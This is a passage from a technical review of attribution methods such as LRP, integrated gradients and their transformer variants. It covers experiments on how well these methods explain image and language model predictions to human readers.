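LRP did about as well as the human maps. ProtoPNet's lead is less impressive because the researchers let it uncover up to a sixth of each picture, while they limited LRP and occlusion to a tenth, or to as much as the human map uncovered if that was more. The human maps were also at a disadvantage. ClickMe doesn't record the order in which players uncovered a picture, so the website began with the pixels that most players had chosen, and it never showed pixels that nobody had chosen.

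The ranking of the maps varied by picture. Human maps needed the fewest pixels for 43 of the 102 pictures, occlusion for 29, LRP for 16 and ProtoPNet for 14. LRP was very efficient for airliners, while occlusion did badly on missiles. The machine maps also highlighted different things from the human maps. LRP's ranking of pixels correlated only weakly with the human one, while those of occlusion and ProtoPNet often showed no correlation or a slightly negative one.

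Dawoud and colleagues take the results as evidence that such explanations can be as good as human ones for recognising natural images. However, a map does well on their test if it shows a person what the object is, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A faithful map for the classifier that relied on the copyright tag would do badly, while a map that always outlined the main object would do well. This is a particular concern for LRP here, because the researchers used a mixture of rules that includes z-plus, which Sixt and colleagues had criticised for producing maps of the second kind. Two of the five researchers, Samek and Lapuschkin, had helped to invent LRP. The team acknowledges a related limit, that showing only the top 10 to 15% of the features may hide Clever Hans behaviour. They also left out negative relevance, so participants never saw evidence against a class.

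Müller and colleagues ran a similar test, showing the same fragments to people and to the network. They used 60 pictures of objects, rooms and landscapes and showed only the most important 5% of each. Two sets of fragments came from people, one based on their eye movements and the other on areas they had outlined. The other two came from applying Grad-CAM and XRAI to a ResNet-152. XRAI computes integrated gradients, divides the picture into connected regions and ranks the regions by their attributions, because people find scattered pixels hard to read.

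In the stricter of two experiments, 24 participants saw a word and then a fragment, and decided whether they matched. Wrong words were always close to the right one, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse or "office" for a dining room. The table gives the share of errors.

| Source of the fragment | Objects | Rooms | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Drawn areas | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
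| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

XRAI was nearly as good as the human fragments for objects but much worse for rooms, and Grad-CAM showed the opposite pattern. The reason is fairly clear from the fragments. In rooms, XRAI's fragments tended to show single areas with sharp edges, such as a chair seat or a dark computer screen, which could belong in many places, while Grad-CAM's tended to show the dishes on a dining table. For lighthouses and windmills, Grad-CAM's fragments often showed the base and missed the more distinctive top. Testing only one kind of picture would therefore have led to the wrong choice of method for the other. Ratings by 32 participants followed the same pattern, with XRAI fragments scoring 8.6 out of 10 for objects and 4.5 for rooms.

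When the network had to classify the same fragments, the machine maps that worked well for people on a given picture largely worked well for the network too. If XRAI had highlighted the chair seat because the network recognises dining rooms by their chairs, the network should have done well with that fragment even though people did not. It also had difficulty, which suggests that the map was at fault rather than the network. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a picture that is 95% black is unlike anything in the network's training data. On the fragments that people had selected, the network's performance diverged from human performance, so areas that help a person recognise a scene need not help a network.

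### Predicting the model's answer

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) directly tested whether maps teach people how a network behaves, which none of the tests above measured. Each participant studied five images with the model's answers and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then saw seven new images without maps and predicted what the model would answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Each participant went through this procedure three times. The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and kept about 240 for each of three tasks, or 30 for each condition. They tested six methods, including integrated gradients but not LRP.

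One comparison group saw no maps. Another saw maps of the parts of the image that naturally catch the eye, which the researchers computed without the model. The retinal trial lacked this second control. If maps help people only by keeping them engaged, maps unrelated to the model should help too.

The first task used a model that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the model had misclassified. The table gives each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps, combined over the three rounds. A score above 1 means the maps helped, and an asterisk marks statistically significant gains.

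| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Irrelevant maps gave no real benefit, so the gains on the first two tasks came from what the maps showed. In the last round on huskies and wolves, participants correctly predicted 73.2% of the model's answers with integrated gradients, 62.9% without maps and 84.1% with Grad-CAM. With about 30 people in each group, the overall gain from integrated gradients on this task was too small to be statistically significant. The gain was significant on the leaves, where participants predicted 85.3% of the answers in the last round with the maps and 78.6% without them.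 No method improved predictions on the foxes.

These results are more encouraging than two earlier ones that Müller and colleagues describe, by Chu and colleagues (2020) and Nguyen and colleagues (2021). In those studies, people classified fully visible images no better with maps than without, and it made no apparent difference whether the maps highlighted relevant or irrelevant areas. However, those studies set a different task. People who can see the whole animal hardly need a map to name it, but they do need some help to discover that a model is relying on the snow.

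Colin and colleagues then looked for a property of the maps that would predict how useful they were. Deletion test scores didn't predict it, and on the first two tasks some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful to people. A good deletion score therefore doesn't guarantee usefulness, but because the test has its own faults, this doesn't prove that faithful maps are less helpful. Simplicity, measured by how much a map's image file could be compressed, was related to usefulness for huskies and wolves but didn't explain the failure on foxes.

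Their preferred explanation is that a map shows which part of a picture affected the model's output, but not which property of that part mattered. If the highlighted area is snow in one picture and grass in another, the reader can infer the property. If it is the ear in both, the reader still doesn't know whether the model is responding to the ear's length, shape or colour. In support of this, they measured how similar the highlighted areas of the two classes looked, using a score that approximates human judgments of similarity. Maps were less useful when these areas were more alike, and for the foxes, every method highlighted areas that looked very alike across the two classes. The evidence is weaker than the number of points on their graph suggests, because there were only three tasks and the fox task differed from the others in more than the similarity of the highlighted areas.

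The participants were also lay people with a few minutes of practice. A retina specialist already knows what a small haemorrhage looks like and may just need to know where it is, so a map that shows only where to look could help an expert more than it would help a lay person comparing foxes. Colin and colleagues caution that the best explanation for a novice might not be the best for an expert.

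## Both methods in language models, 2020 to 2026

Attribution maps should suit text better than photographs, because a reader learns more from a highlighted word, which already has a meaning, than from a highlighted ear on a fox. But most current language models are transformers, and their architecture makes both methods harder to use. Transformer layers multiply activations together and rescale them, and LRP's original rules cover neither operation. Integrated gradients works on transformers unchanged, but it needs many passes through models that can have billions of parameters.

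### Inside a transformer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. BERT-base, a small and widely studied model, uses 768 numbers per token. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to what it received. To choose the next token, a model that generates text compares the final list at the last position with a learned list for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each of those tokens a score called a logit.

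Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head computes three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens it can see, turns the resulting scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up the values using those weights:

o_j = Σ_i a_ji · v_i

Here o_j is the head's output at position j, v_i is the value of token i, and a_ji is the weight on token i at position j. Each layer's second block, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a steady range by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

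### Where relevance gets lost

LRP-0 divides relevance in proportion to the terms of a weighted sum. A product of two activations has no such terms, so the natural extension is gradient × input, which gives the same result as LRP-0 on ReLU networks. Suppose an attention head gives a token a weight of 0.5 and the token's value is 4, so the output is 2. The gradient is 4 with respect to the weight and 0.5 with respect to the value. Gradient × input therefore assigns 2 to each factor, and the total relevance doubles to 4.

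Layer normalisation has the opposite effect and can reduce the total relevance to zero. For example, the numbers 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become 1 and −1. Raising the 3 slightly still gives 1 and −1, so every gradient is zero and an output of 1 passes no relevance back. Longer lists have non-zero gradients, but gradient × input still sums to zero over the list, because multiplying all the numbers by the same factor leaves the normalised result unchanged. Many transformers apply normalisation just before computing the logits, so the total relevance can fall to zero at that step.

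*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports a measurement on real models that fits this account. Across 200 factual sentences, the gap between the sum of the gradient × input attributions and the logit averaged 1.01 relative to the logit, about what one would expect if the attributions added up to almost zero.

### Conservative LRP and AttnLRP

Ameen Ali and colleagues published one repair in 2022, conservative LRP. It treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants, so both operations become weighted sums and the basic rule applies again. For attention, all the relevance goes to the values:

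R(v_i) = Σ_j (a_ji · v_i / o_j) · R_j

For the normalisation of N numbers, with δ_ij equal to 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, the rule is:

R(x_i) = Σ_j x_i · (δ_ij − 1/N) / (x_j − mean) · R_j

If the first normalised number in the example has a relevance of 1, this rule gives 1.5 to the 3 and −0.5 to the 1, which add up to 1. The drawback is that no relevance reaches the queries and keys. If a question word makes a head attend to a date, the date receives relevance through that head and the question word receives none.

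AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also passes relevance to the attention weights. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, set out its two main rules. The rule for products divides relevance in proportion to the contributions and gives half to each factor:

R(a_ji) = Σ_p a_ji · v_ip · R_jp / (2·o_jp + ε)

The sum runs over the entries p of the output, and summing over the positions j instead gives the relevance of v_ip. The rule for the softmax comes from a Taylor expansion:

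R(x_i) = x_i · (R_i − s_i · Σ_j R_j)

Here x_i is the score that enters the softmax, s_i is the weight that comes out, and R_i is the relevance of that weight.

An attention head with two input tokens illustrates the difference. If the tokens' scores are 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. With values of 4 and 2, the output is 3.76.

| Method | Value of token 1 | Value of token 2 | Score of token 1 | Score of token 2 | Sum |
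|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3.52 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0 | 4.18 |
| Conservative LRP | 3.52 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 3.76 |
| AttnLRP | 1.76 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0 | 2.09 |

Within this one head, AttnLRP gives exactly half of gradient × input, so both rank the inputs in the same order. Each layer adds the head's output to the layer's own input, so without the halving, the relevance that passes through heads would grow compared with the relevance that bypasses them. AttnLRP also loses relevance, 1.67 in this case, and its softmax rule has the old problem of saturation. If the first score were 5 instead of 2, the score's relevance would fall from 0.21 to 0.03.

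The practical difference between the two repairs seems small. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 60 cases in which a language model had chosen a wrong token. They masked the highest-ranked input tokens one by one until the model no longer preferred the wrong token.

| Method | Average tokens masked | Cases in which the choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
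| Conservative LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Tan and colleagues call the gap between the two LRP methods marginal. Both methods clearly beat the plain gradient, but a wrong answer can change and still be wrong, and a prompt with masked words is an unfamiliar input.

AttnLRP differed more from the gradient methods in a test on image transformers, which treat patches of a picture as tokens. Lee and Millan Arias deleted the patches of 1,000 images from most to least relevant and then in reverse, and measured the area between the two curves. AttnLRP scored 1.46, integrated gradients 0.10 and gradient × input about zero. Their own program also reached 1.46 with a setting that passed relevance only through the values and skipped the softmax. This setting in effect handles attention as conservative LRP does, so the good result did not depend on passing relevance through the queries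 and keys.

### Relevance carried by word position

Attention on its own ignores word order, so a transformer needs separate information about position. Older models add a position vector to each embedding. LLaMA and many other recent models instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the match between them depends on how far apart the tokens are.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers assign nothing to position. When the model adds a position vector P_i to an embedding E_i, part of the relevance belongs to P_i:

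R(P_i) = P_i · R(z_i) / (P_i + E_i + ε)

R(z_i), the relevance of the sum of a token's word embedding and position vector, is divided between the two in proportion to their values. If an entry of the embedding is 3, the matching entry of the position vector is 1 and their sum has a relevance of 8, then 6 belongs to the word and 2 to its position. A method that reports only the word's share breaks conservation. Bakish and colleagues pass half of the relevance of each rotated query and key to the rotation, and record the result separately for every layer. A token's final score is the sum of its positive word relevance and its positive position relevance.

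They compared rankings in a test that builds a text up from its most relevant tokens. Higher figures are better.

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position only | Word and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.806 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, multiple choice | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, next token | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

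The combined method scored best in every row, but by small margins. More surprisingly, position alone did about as well as AttnLRP. Each position belongs to a token, so ranking by position also ranks the tokens by how much their queries and keys mattered. Conservative LRP discards this part of the relevance.

On a second measure, the error in the model's output, the position-only version reduced AttnLRP's figure for Tiny-LLaMA by 51% and the combined version by 39%, although the paper's text gives the 51% as the combined version's result. The final step drops the negative values, so the scores no longer conserve relevance and cannot show evidence against an answer.

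### One rule for each operation

The AttnLRP software supports a fixed list of models and needs a modified copy of each. Lee and Millan Arias avoid this by writing rules for basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of for whole layers. Their program, DynamicLRP, follows the record of operations that machine-learning software keeps for backpropagation.

This record leaves out some numbers that LRP needs. In a sum a + b, the slope with respect to each term is always 1, so the software doesn't store a or b, but LRP needs their values to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP postpones this step, continues down the record until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b, and then completes the step. With 47 rules, it covered all but 25 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including speech recognisers and Mamba, a language model without attention.

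A method can have a rule for every operation and still get some of the rules wrong. For an addition a + b, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance between a and b in proportion to their absolute sizes. Bach and colleagues had warned against this kind of split in 2015 because it hides opposing contributions.

The tests on text are also weak evidence of faithfulness. On questions whose answers appear in a given passage, the highest-ranked token lay inside the model's answer 97.5% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. But a method that only highlighted the answer would score 100% without showing why the model chose it.

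### Integrated gradients with one score per word

Integrated gradients assigns a number to every entry of every embedding. For a sentence of 20 tokens in BERT-base, this makes 15,360 numbers, and a single entry has no meaning that a reader could use. The usual solution is to add up the attributions of all the entries x_id in a token's embedding:

IG(token i) = Σ_d IG(x_id)

*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) uses this sum. The sum preserves completeness, so the token scores still add up to the change in the output. It also doesn't depend on the choice of axes for the embedding space, because rotating all the embeddings and adjusting the model to match leaves the sum unchanged.

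Some programs instead report the Euclidean length of the list of attributions, which has neither property. If a token's three largest attributions are 0.9, −0.7 and 0.1, their sum is 0.3 and their Euclidean length is 1.14. A token whose attributions almost cancel can therefore rank near the top by length and near the bottom by sum.

The computation needed for integrated gradients depends on the number of steps and the number of output tokens explained. Each token of a generated answer is a separate prediction, so explaining a 200-token answer with 100 steps takes 20,000 forward and 20,000 backward passes, compared with 200 of each for AttnLRP. Masking each input token in turn takes less computation than integrated gradients for a short prompt, but not for one of 12,000 tokens.

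The extra computation improves on simpler gradients. Jantsch and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by keeping only the highest-ranked tokens, then blanking only those tokens. The score is the probability of the correct next token in the first case minus its probability in the second, summed over a range of cut-offs.

| Ranking | Facts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
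| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention weight | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |

Integrated gradients did much better than gradient × input on all three tasks, but a ranking by the model's attention weights, which needs only one forward pass, did better still. Researchers have distrusted attention weights as explanations since 2019 because the weights often disagree with other measures of importance. In reading comprehension, the model probably attends to the words it is about to copy, which would make the weights a good guide to which words matter in that task. But attention also did better on the factual sentences, so copying can't be the whole reason.

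Suzuki and colleagues apply integrated gradients inside BERT, from the tokens entering a layer to those leaving it. A layer outputs a list of numbers rather than one score, so they explain the distance between that output and the output at the baseline. They then compare attributions for a whole layer with the product of the shares for its attention heads and its MLP. The two agreed best when the baseline for attention was the embedding of the token under study. But the token then matches its baseline and gets zero attribution, like the black pixels in the killer whale photograph, so they have to estimate its share by other means.

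### Why this word and not that one

A map for a single logit can highlight words that matter little to the choice between completions. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The word "France" might add 5 to the logits of both "Paris" and "Lyon", while "capital" adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and 1 to that of "Lyon". A map for "Paris" alone would rank "France" highest, even though only "capital" favours "Paris" over "Lyon".

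Contrastive attribution explains the difference between two logits. Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig proposed it for language models in 2022. If h is the final list of numbers at the last position and u is the learned list for a token, the quantity to explain is:

Δℓ = ℓ(chosen) − ℓ(alternative) = h · (u_chosen − u_alternative)

In the example, "France" now receives 0 and "capital" receives 2. A positive attribution supports the chosen token and a negative one supports the alternative. Because integrated gradients is linear, its contrastive map is the difference between the two separate maps, and computing it directly takes no more computation than one map.

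Explaining why a model gave one answer rather than another is close to how people often explain things. It suits debugging, where the alternative is the answer the model should have given. The user has to choose the alternative, and using a different one changes the question being answered. Tan and colleagues tried three other alternatives in each of 12 cases, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most supported the wrong choice stayed the same.

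### Explaining a language model's mistakes

Tan and colleagues combined contrastive attribution with AttnLRP to study mistakes that small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, made on four common benchmarks. For each mistake, four larger language models proposed the first token that went wrong, and people checked the proposals. Replacing the wrong token with an alternative had to lead to a correct answer, and the wrong token's logit had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1.

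| Benchmark | Task | Average input tokens | Failures | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| MATH | mathematics | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | programming | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |
| GAIA2 | tasks for an agent using tools | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |

Contrastive attribution left about two thirds of all failures on IFEval and GAIA2 unexplained, because no single replacement token could be confirmed to repair the answer. Many mistakes probably build up over several steps, and the method can only explain those caused by a single token choice.

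Among the usable cases from the first three benchmarks, the researchers analysed 57 in detail. The input map gave a visible clue in 34 of them. For the other 23, they built an attribution graph, which traces relevance from token to token and layer to layer. The graph helped with some, but many of the mathematical failures remained unexplained. In one, the model wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then added the digit 0 instead of 1. This error arose in the model's arithmetic rather than from any word in the prompt, so a map of the input can't show it.

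The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant word. For example, one user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style with no commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. In the map that compares the comma with the word "and", the instruction about commas did not count against the comma. In the same map for the larger Qwen3-4B, the instruction clearly did. A second pattern was too much weight on an irrelevant token, which was especially common in programming and agent tasks.

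These findings need some caution. "Explained" here means that a person who already knew the mistake could see a reason for it in the map, which tests plausibility. At first, two researchers sorting the same cases into three outcomes agreed on only 71% of the instruction cases and about half of the others. After discussing the categories, they agreed on 88% of 34 programming cases. There was no control with irrelevant maps like the one Colin and colleagues used. Saying that a model broke an instruction because it gave the instruction too little weight also comes close to restating the failure.

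The same concern applies to Tan and colleagues' comparison of model sizes. In larger models that corrected a mistake, the relevance of the instruction, the request and the answer so far all moved towards the correct token. They take this as evidence of genuine improvement. Part of the shift follows from the arithmetic, since attributions that roughly sum to a logit difference must change when the difference changes sign. Where the shift occurred is informative, because the words of the instruction supported the correct token on average in the larger models but not in the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

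### From words to heads and neurons

The attribution graphs already go beyond the input, and many researchers now want to know which internal parts of a model produced an answer. Activation patching tests this directly. Researchers run the model on two prompts, such as the same sentence with different names, and record the activations. They then repeat the first run with a single part, such as an attention head, set to its activation from the second, and measure how the output changes. This method actually intervenes on the model's activations, but it needs a separate forward pass for every part tested.

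Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates all these effects from one gradient. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give the formula for a part H whose activation is h(b) on the first prompt and h(s) on the second:

score(H) = (h(b) − h(s)) · ∂ℓ/∂H

The slope comes from the first prompt, and ℓ is usually a difference between two logits. This is gradient × input with the second prompt as the baseline, so it has the same saturation problem.

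A variant based on integrated gradients averages the slope over m points between the two prompts:

score(H) = (h(b) − h(s)) · (1/m) · Σ_k ∂ℓ/∂H (at the k-th point)

Integrated gradients deals with saturation but needs m backward passes, which in a large model is still far fewer than one run per part.

RelP, short for relevance patching, keeps the difference in activations but replaces the slope with the coefficient that LRP uses to pass relevance back. In the normalisation example, suppose the first of the numbers 3 and 1 becomes 1 on the second prompt. The two numbers are now equal, so the first normalised value falls from 1 to 0. The slope is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect. Conservative LRP holds the standard deviation constant, which makes the coefficient one half. RelP multiplies this by the change of 2 and correctly predicts a fall of 1. RelP's estimate is not always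 better than attribution patching's. If the 3 becomes 2 instead, the normalised value stays at 1, but RelP predicts a fall of one half.

Such estimates match real interventions better for some parts of a model than for others. Arora and colleagues compared how several methods ranked attention heads and MLP blocks. AttnLRP and expected gradients gave rankings similar to those from real replacements, while the weaker gradient methods gave different rankings, mainly of the MLP blocks. The results of plain attribution patching therefore deserve more trust for heads than for MLP blocks.

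### Carrying a target back, or learning the scores

Jantsch and colleagues proposed target propagation in 2026 as a faster replacement for patching. It starts with the output token's learned vector and carries it backwards through the model. At each layer, the result gives the direction of change that would raise the token's logit. The method scores each head or neuron by how far its output points in that direction. Scoring them all takes one forward and one backward pass.

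They checked the scores of all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against activation patching, on sentences where the model must work out which of two people received something. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same, but the rank correlation across all heads was only 0.39. They attribute this to about 900 heads that had almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise. This explanation is reasonable, because the rank correlation was 0.905 among the heads that did have an effect.

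On the three word-ranking tests above, target propagation scored 28.1, 74.8 and 30.2, better than every method in the table. However, the table did not include AttnLRP, the method most similar to it. By default, target propagation gives half of a head's credit to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. AttnLRP's halving rule produces the same split, and target propagation also uses AttnLRP's softmax rule. The results may therefore support LRP as much as the new method. The best share of credit for the values and similar content was 50% to 70% when ranking words, but about 20% when ranking internal parts.

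Matryoshka Attribution learns its scores by training. At each step, it draws a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring parts as they are, and moves the others towards their activations from the second prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of simple training, the expected scores match a form of integrated gradients. Further training can move the scores away from this form. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to the learned scores, because they need not be complete.

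On a public benchmark for finding the parts responsible for a behaviour, the method averaged 5.6, against 1.95 for the next-best method. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise this measure because it has no upper limit and mainly rewards large sets of parts. They added a second measure, which rewards small sets that preserve the answer. Integrated gradients did well on this measure, and for some kinds of part it slightly outperformed the learned scores unless the training favoured small values of k.

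The learned scores also describe a whole task rather than one prediction. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the same two attention heads ranked high for addition, subtraction and calculations with months. This helps researchers find where the model does arithmetic, but finding out why it got a particular sum wrong still requires a method that explains individual predictions.

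## People's explanations against both methods in one experiment, 2024

Most of the experiments with readers used pictures, and the tests on language models mainly checked attributions against the model's own behaviour. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, combined text, readers and human explanations in one study. They first asked people to explain their own answers to reading questions. They then computed integrated gradients and conservative LRP maps for a language model's answers and compared them with the words people had highlighted. Finally, they gave new readers one kind of explanation or another and asked them to judge whether an answer was right.

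### Reasons people gave for their own answers

The questions came from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages, where each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. The researchers chose 40 questions about passages of 125 to 175 words. The language model had answered half of the questions wrongly.

Forty people each answered four questions and explained why their answers were correct. For each question, they were randomly assigned to either highlight words in the passage or write in a text box. The researchers collected 74 highlighted explanations, averaging 14.6 words, and 82 written ones, averaging 15.6 words. They judged 88.5% of the answers to be correct.

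Two raters sorted the written explanations into four categories. A first scheme with nine had proved confusing.

| Category | Number | What the writer did |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 60 | Copied or paraphrased the passage, often saying where the words were |
| Explanation | 6 | Cleared up a confusing point, or contrasted the answer with a wrong one |
| Misunderstanding | 9 | Argued for a wrong answer |
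| Poor attempt | 7 | Wrote something irrelevant or incomplete |

The raters agreed on 86.6% of the cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.71. They settled the other eleven cases by discussion.

One of the six real explanations was for a question about the upper range of fees for non-boarding students at British public schools. The passage listed £21,000 for day pupils and £27,000 for boarders, and the participant explained that the second figure applies to boarders. An attribution map could colour both figures, perhaps with opposite signs, but it could not state the reason for rejecting the larger one. Another participant pointed out that a word in parentheses is usually a translation. The passage does not state this convention, so a map could not credit any word in the passage for it.

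The task may explain why 60 of the 82 writers just repeated the passage. In SQuAD the answer is in the passage, so quoting the right sentence is often the best justification available, as well as the quickest. Questions that require combining several facts, or judging an author's tone, could easily produce a different mix of explanations. The result is therefore weak evidence that people naturally explain by pointing to parts of the text, much as an attribution map does.

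### An overlap score that is really an average

The language model was a version of BERT with about 335 million parameters, already trained on SQuAD. It answers by choosing the first and last tokens of a stretch of text. Each choice has its own attribution map, and the researchers averaged the two. They used a baseline of zeros for integrated gradients.

To compare these maps with the human highlights, let x_i be 1 if a person highlighted word i and 0 otherwise, and let y_i be the word's attribution. The overlap is

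overlap = mean of (1 − |x_i − y_i|) over all words with x_i = 1

The formula counts only words for which x_i is 1, so if no attribution is above 1, each term reduces to y_i. The overlap is therefore the average attribution of the words the person highlighted.

| Method | Person and model both right or both wrong | One right and the other wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative LRP | 21.55% | 15.86% |
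| Integrated gradients | 23.68% | 20.82% |

Two methods can get the same overlap score even when one finds more of the words a person highlighted, so 21.55% is not the share of words that the two maps have in common. Suppose a person highlights four words. One method gives them attributions of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and gives every other word less than 0.1. Its top four words match the person's, yet its overlap is only 20%. A second method gives the same four words 0.8, 0, 0 and 0 and spreads moderate attributions over the rest of the passage. Its overlap is also 20%, although it found only one of the four words.

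The score also ignores words that only the method highlighted, so a map that gave every word an attribution of 1 would score 100%. Pafla and colleagues left these words out because people highlight few words, so in a long passage two maps could score well just by agreeing on the blank ones. The usual score for outlines on X-rays, applied to words, would solve this without rewarding a map that highlights every word, but it would first require a cut-off for the attributions.

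Which method overlaps more with the human highlights also depends on how many attributions are counted. Pafla and colleagues found more overlap for integrated gradients when they included all the attributions, but more for conservative LRP when they kept only the highest, for example the top 15.

Conservative LRP gained little further overlap beyond 15 words, and people had also highlighted about 15 words on average. The researchers therefore showed only the top 15 words of each machine map in the next part of the experiment, hoping to make the maps look more human. The cut probably made the maps easier to read, but it meant that participants judged them without seeing a complete set of integrated gradients or a conserved total of relevance.

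### Judging answers with and without help

In the last part, 136 new participants each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, without knowing how many were wrong. They could see the passage as they judged. The researchers divided them into nine groups of at least 15 people, and each group saw one kind of explanation or none. All the participants believed that an AI had produced the answers and explanations, even the explanations that people had written. This kept prejudice for or against machines out of the ratings.

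Two of the groups were controls for the content of the explanations. One saw only the answer highlighted in the passage, and the other read sentences extracted from it.

| Explanation | Correct judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Highlights** | | |
| Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 | 80.8% |
| Conservative LRP | 87 of 120 | 72.5% |
| Human highlights | 92 of 128 | 71.9% |
| Answer only | 86 of 120 | 71.7% |
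| No highlights | 95 of 120 | 79.2% |
| **Text** | | |
| Human explanation | 92 of 120 | 76.7% |
| ChatGPT | 81 of 120 | 67.5% |
| Extracts from the passage | 81 of 120 | 67.5% |
| No text | 87 of 120 | 72.5% |

The highlight groups and the text groups judged different sets of questions, and the text set was somewhat harder, so the two halves of the table are not comparable. Within each half, the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.28 for highlights and p = 0.33 for text).

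People shown integrated gradients made the most correct judgements, but only two more than people shown no highlights. The lead over conservative LRP was 8.3 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −2 to 19. That interval is too narrow because it treats the 120 judgements in each group as independent, when 15 people made eight each.

Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to detect the effects one might expect. They cite a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), in which adding explanations to an AI's advice changed performance by as little as 0.07 standard deviations. An 80% chance of detecting an effect that small would require two groups of about 3,200 people each. The result is therefore compatible with no effect or a small effect in either direction.

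The ratings differed more clearly. Participants found human highlights more helpful than those from either method (p < 0.001 for both), and rated them an average of 1.2 points higher than those from integrated gradients on a five-point scale. They also took longer to judge answers with integrated gradients than with human highlights.

Participants also rated highlighting the answer alone as more helpful than either machine map, and about as helpful as the human highlights, even though it gives no reason for the answer. The ratings therefore don't show that people found better reasons than the methods did. Perhaps participants mainly wanted to find the right place in the passage quickly. A block of words around the answer helps with that more than 15 words scattered over the passage, whatever the scattered words reveal about the model.

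The passages also left little for an explanation to add. People could check the answer by reading 150 words, and the group without highlights did so in almost four out of five cases. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) makes this point more generally and reanalyzes two earlier experiments in which people judged texts with an AI's help. All three kinds of explanation improved decisions about whether a text was deceptive, but they helped little with judging a text's sentiment because they offered hardly any information that people did not already have.

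### What the comparison with people left uncontrolled

The researchers needed human explanations that supported wrong answers, so they used highlights or text from people who had made mistakes and showed those people's answers. The groups with machine maps saw BERT's mistakes instead. A person's mistake may be easier or harder to spot than BERT's, which would affect the results regardless of the explanation.

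The researchers gave ChatGPT the passage, the question and BERT's answer, and told it to explain why that answer was correct, even when it was wrong. ChatGPT had no access to BERT's calculations. The result in the table therefore measures how a fluent justification affects readers, not whether ChatGPT can explain BERT or itself.

All the highlight groups also worked on the same eight questions, four of which came with wrong answers. One unusually tempting wrong answer could therefore have affected a quarter of a participant's chances to catch an error. Recruiting more people would not fix this, because the results would still depend on the same four wrong answers.

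### Whether convincing explanations hide errors

Participants accepted 515 of the 544 right answers (94.7%), but also 261 of the 544 wrong ones (48%). Almost all the room for improvement was therefore in catching wrong answers.

The 106 participants who saw an explanation of some kind also rated their trust in the AI. Those who trusted it more made fewer correct judgements, with a correlation of −0.38. Satisfaction and perceived helpfulness showed weaker correlations in the same direction, −0.25 and −0.26.

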